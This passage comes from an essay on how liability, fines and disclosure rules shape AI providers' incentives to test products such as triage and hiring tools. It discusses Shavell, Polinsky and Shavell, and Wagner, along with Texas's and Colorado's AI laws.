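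- No study: 0.25 × 0.10 × €1.66 million = €41,500
- Study, then fix any defect: €200,000 + 0.25 × €300,000 = €275,000
- Study, then release anyway: €200,000 + 0.25 × 0.80 × €1.66 million = €532,000

The provider saves money by not testing. Even if the study were free, the provider would lose money by testing, because it would still expect to spend €75,000 on repairs. But if patients' losses count too, skipping the study costs €415,000 on average, so testing and fixing is better for the provider and patients combined.

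Now suppose the law requires the study. The authority discovers a missing study 20% of the time and fines the provider €600,000, the AI Act's maximum for a small company with a turnover of €20 million. Courts also hold the missing study against the provider, so families recover compensation for 60% of the harm. Skipping the study now costs the provider €120,000 in expected fines and €249,000 in compensation.

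| Provider's choice | Testing is voluntary | Not testing is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No study | €41,500 | €369,000 |
| Study, then fix any defect | €275,000 | €275,000 |
| Study, then release anyway | €532,000 | €532,000 |

Testing and fixing is now the cheapest choice. Neither the fine nor the higher compensation would have been enough alone. With only the fine, the authority would have to discover about 39% of missing studies to make testing worthwhile. These percentages are guesses, and a company that worries about its reputation, or expects to sell the tool for many years, would test sooner.

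### Regulation before harm and liability after it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) lists four factors for deciding when governments should regulate safety in advance and when they should make people pay for harm afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and the administrative costs.

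An earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses some of this as a formula. A company facing only liability spends an amount x on care to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, q the chance that the victim sues, h the harm and y the company's assets. The best amount of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. If the harm is €1.66 million, the company owns €1 million and the chance of a suit is 10%, the company behaves as though the harm were €100,000, because an accident would give it a 10% chance of losing its €1 million.

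A regulator can require a minimum level of care, but it doesn't know each company's risk, so a single standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell shows that combining regulation with liability is often best. The required minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. This would support requiring a modest test of every triage tool and relying on liability to encourage further tests of tools meant for hospitals with many elderly patients.

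Shavell's basic model assumes that companies already know how much harm they could do, so it can't explain why a company would avoid finding out. He addressed that question in a 1992 paper, quoted in Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). If courts judge a company by what it actually knew, information can leave the company worse off, and it may refuse to get any "no matter how cheaply it can be done", as with the free study above.

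In principle, negligence law already judges a company by what it should have known, which reduces the incentive to avoid testing. Recklessness depends on what the company was actually aware of, so the incentive is harder to remove there.

### Disclosure rules and lost sales

A company may also avoid a test because a bad result would drive customers away. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never tested. Suppose that two of ten triage companies publish good results, two hide bad ones and six never tested. A hospital sees eight companies with no published results, and the two with bad results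 benefit from looking the same as the six that never tested.

If disclosure is mandatory, buyers learn everything the companies know, but the companies choose to learn less because they can't hide a bad result. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better for society. Polinsky and Shavell get the same result when companies are liable for negligence, but only because they assume that every company meets the standard of care and never has to pay damages. Their model therefore leaves out the extra liability that a failed test can create.

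Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, since buyers know they will be compensated and don't need to know the risk. If users can take precautions, the company has a reason to publish unfavorable test results. For example, a triage provider that pays for every missed emergency saves money by telling nurses to recheck patients over 80.

Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also perfectly control how much companies test, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it can. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Similarly, a rule that set one sample size for all emergency patients could leave out the oldest.

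### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Wagner, a US law professor, argues that American courts give makers of toxic products "immunity for ignorance". Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure has to produce research showing that the product can cause it. Often only the manufacturer could have done that research, and if it didn't, the claim fails. A manufacturer that does test can't count on legal protection. Some courts protect companies whose research was state of the art, but a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short and use the results against the company.

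This is also her objection to Shavell's view that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate risks. He assumed that victims could get the information elsewhere. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the company still pays nothing if nobody can prove that its product caused the harm.

To see how much testing companies do, Wagner started with 109 chemicals that were on a US right-to-know list and had little safety information. She dropped 66, mostly because of inconsistent names or problems searching for them, and compared patents, safety studies and published court opinions for the other 43. A chemical typically appeared in ten to a thousand times as many patents as toxicity studies. Patents, a sign of commercial interest, had almost no correlation with long-term animal studies (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but correlated moderately (0.6)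 with studies of disease in exposed people.

The number of court opinions about a chemical was strongly correlated with the number of such human studies. In separate case studies of benzene and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, claims increased after research suggested a risk.

This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits stopped anyone from testing, and Wagner says there was no way to prove that. She chose the chemicals because little was known about them, so they aren't typical, and companies may have kept some tests secret. Lawsuits also prompt research, which would produce the same correlation even if no company had avoided a test. Wagner cites Joseph Sanders's finding that the large number of Bendectin claims attracted scientists to the subject.

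Wagner limits her argument to harm that appears long after exposure, since people can prove immediate injuries more easily. A missed heart attack becomes obvious within hours, and the hospital has records of it. Hiring software is more like the chemicals she writes about. A rejected applicant of 60 sees only one rejection and can't tell that the software turns down older people more often, because only the employer or the provider has the figures to show it.

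### Ways to make testing pay

The most direct remedy is to make tests compulsory, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, but then companies with safe products must pay for tests too. In the example above, three studies in four would find nothing wrong.

Courts could also order tests. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Albert Lin proposes treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to prove an injury first. Another law professor, Alexandra Lahav, proposes a "knowledge remedy" under which courts would make companies produce missing research. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a critique from the defence side, replies that one study of disease in a population rarely settles what caused the disease, and that drug makers already face extensive testing requirements.

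A court can instead presume negligence and causation when evidence is missing. In *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence*, a 1995 Alaska case that Wagner cites, the court held that a hospital that lost medical records could bear the burden of disproving both. But a company that never ran a test has no records to lose or withhold, so the presumption must cover missing tests as well. The presumption can also make a company pay for harm it didn't cause, particularly a small company with poor record-keeping.

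Confidentiality makes it safer for staff to be frank. Since 2005, US law has protected much of the analysis that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, although patients can still get their medical records. The same approach could protect the triage team's discussion of a failed test while leaving the result unprotected. If the result were protected too, companies would have a reason to label every test an internal review, and a patient's family might never learn of the failure.

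Aviation has a scheme that protects people who report their own mistakes. A US pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the flying rules to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the authorities can still record the violation. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches. A similar scheme for AI would encourage reports of near misses, such as a heart attack that a nurse caught after an AI triage tool had given the patient too low a priority. But an AI company may risk more than a fine, because it can lose customers by reporting a problem with its product.

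Several US states protect companies that follow a recognised framework for data security. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* compares these laws. Ohio gives companies with suitable controls a defence to tort claims. Tennessee rules out class-action liability unless the breach resulted from gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct. Connecticut allows tort claims but generally excludes punitive damages. The drawbacks of this approach depend on how good the framework is and how much compensation the victims lose.

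### The Texas defence for violations found through testing

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, has been in force since January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Worse results for a protected group aren't enough by themselves to prove intent to discriminate.

A court can't hold a defendant liable under the law if the defendant discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from others or by following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* lists compliance with a framework as a separate defence, but the law's wording connects it to violations found through an internal review.

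The testing defence has limited use because the rule covers only intentional discrimination. A company that discriminates by accident hasn't broken the rule, and one that set out to discriminate doesn't need a test to discover it. The defence might help if managers discovered that one of their teams had discriminated on purpose. The defence also doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it finds. A court could decide that continuing after the discovery is a new, intentional violation, but a company could argue otherwise.

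The law also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although the chapter's main prohibitions concern intent, not care. The phrase may be left over from an earlier bill by the same sponsor, which would have imposed a duty of care.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and must first give 60 days' notice. A company avoids the suit if it fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies. Otherwise penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with daily penalties if the violation continues. The attorney general can't seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so a company doesn't risk one while it tests a system before release. After a complaint, however, the attorney general can demand the company's performance measures and any known limitations of the system.

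A triage provider that forgot about older patients would not have broken the Texas prohibitions. The family of a patient who died could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. The testing defence doesn't appear to apply to those claims, so a failed study would remain evidence against the provider. The law therefore barely changes the costs in the table. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the law's 2025 wording probably still stands.

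### Colorado's lost presumption

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a company had complied with the Act's rules on documentation, risk management and impact assessment, a court would have presumed that it took reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The 2024 Act would also have made companies report known discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, that duty by itself would have discouraged companies from looking for discrimination. The compulsory impact assessments would have worked against that effect.

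None of this took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and without that duty the presumption has no purpose.

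The replacement for Colorado's AI Act applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and keep records. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

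People can still sue under existing discrimination law. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to their responsibility, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

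Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects companies to keep using governance frameworks to show reasonable care. They may do so, but without the presumption of reasonable care, a court is free to give that evidence little weight. A bank that never compares its loan approvals by race will also have fewer documents that could be used against it than a bank that does.

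### Whether companies that test deserve protection

Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas law, defends giving companies a chance to correct violations. In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, he says that "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties". If this leads a company to look for a defect and repair it, patients gain more than they would from a lawsuit after an injury. Wagner's work partly supports him, since she thinks ignorance is more attractive to companies because testing well doesn't reliably protect them.

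But protecting providers from liability just for testing can encourage them to release tools with known defects. If the triage provider owed nothing for any defect its study had revealed, running the study and releasing the tool anyway would cost €200,000, compared with €275,000 for testing and fixing it. Even if the law required the study, the provider would save money by ignoring the result. The protection has to depend on fixing the defect, or at least on restricting the tool and warning hospitals. Neither kind of protection would persuade the provider to run a voluntary study, because skipping it costs only €41,500.

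Protecting companies from liability when they follow a framework can also reward paperwork if nobody checks the substance. Injured patients would lose compensation too, which was Justice Ginsburg's objection in *Riegel*.

Connecticut's approach to data breaches avoids much of this loss. A similar rule for AI would spare a company punitive damages if the company had tested properly and acted on the results, but injured patients could still claim compensation. The rule would do little for rejected job applicants who never discover that the software treated them unfairly. For hiring software, compulsory tests by age, sex and race would probably do more good, provided that someone outside the company sees the results.
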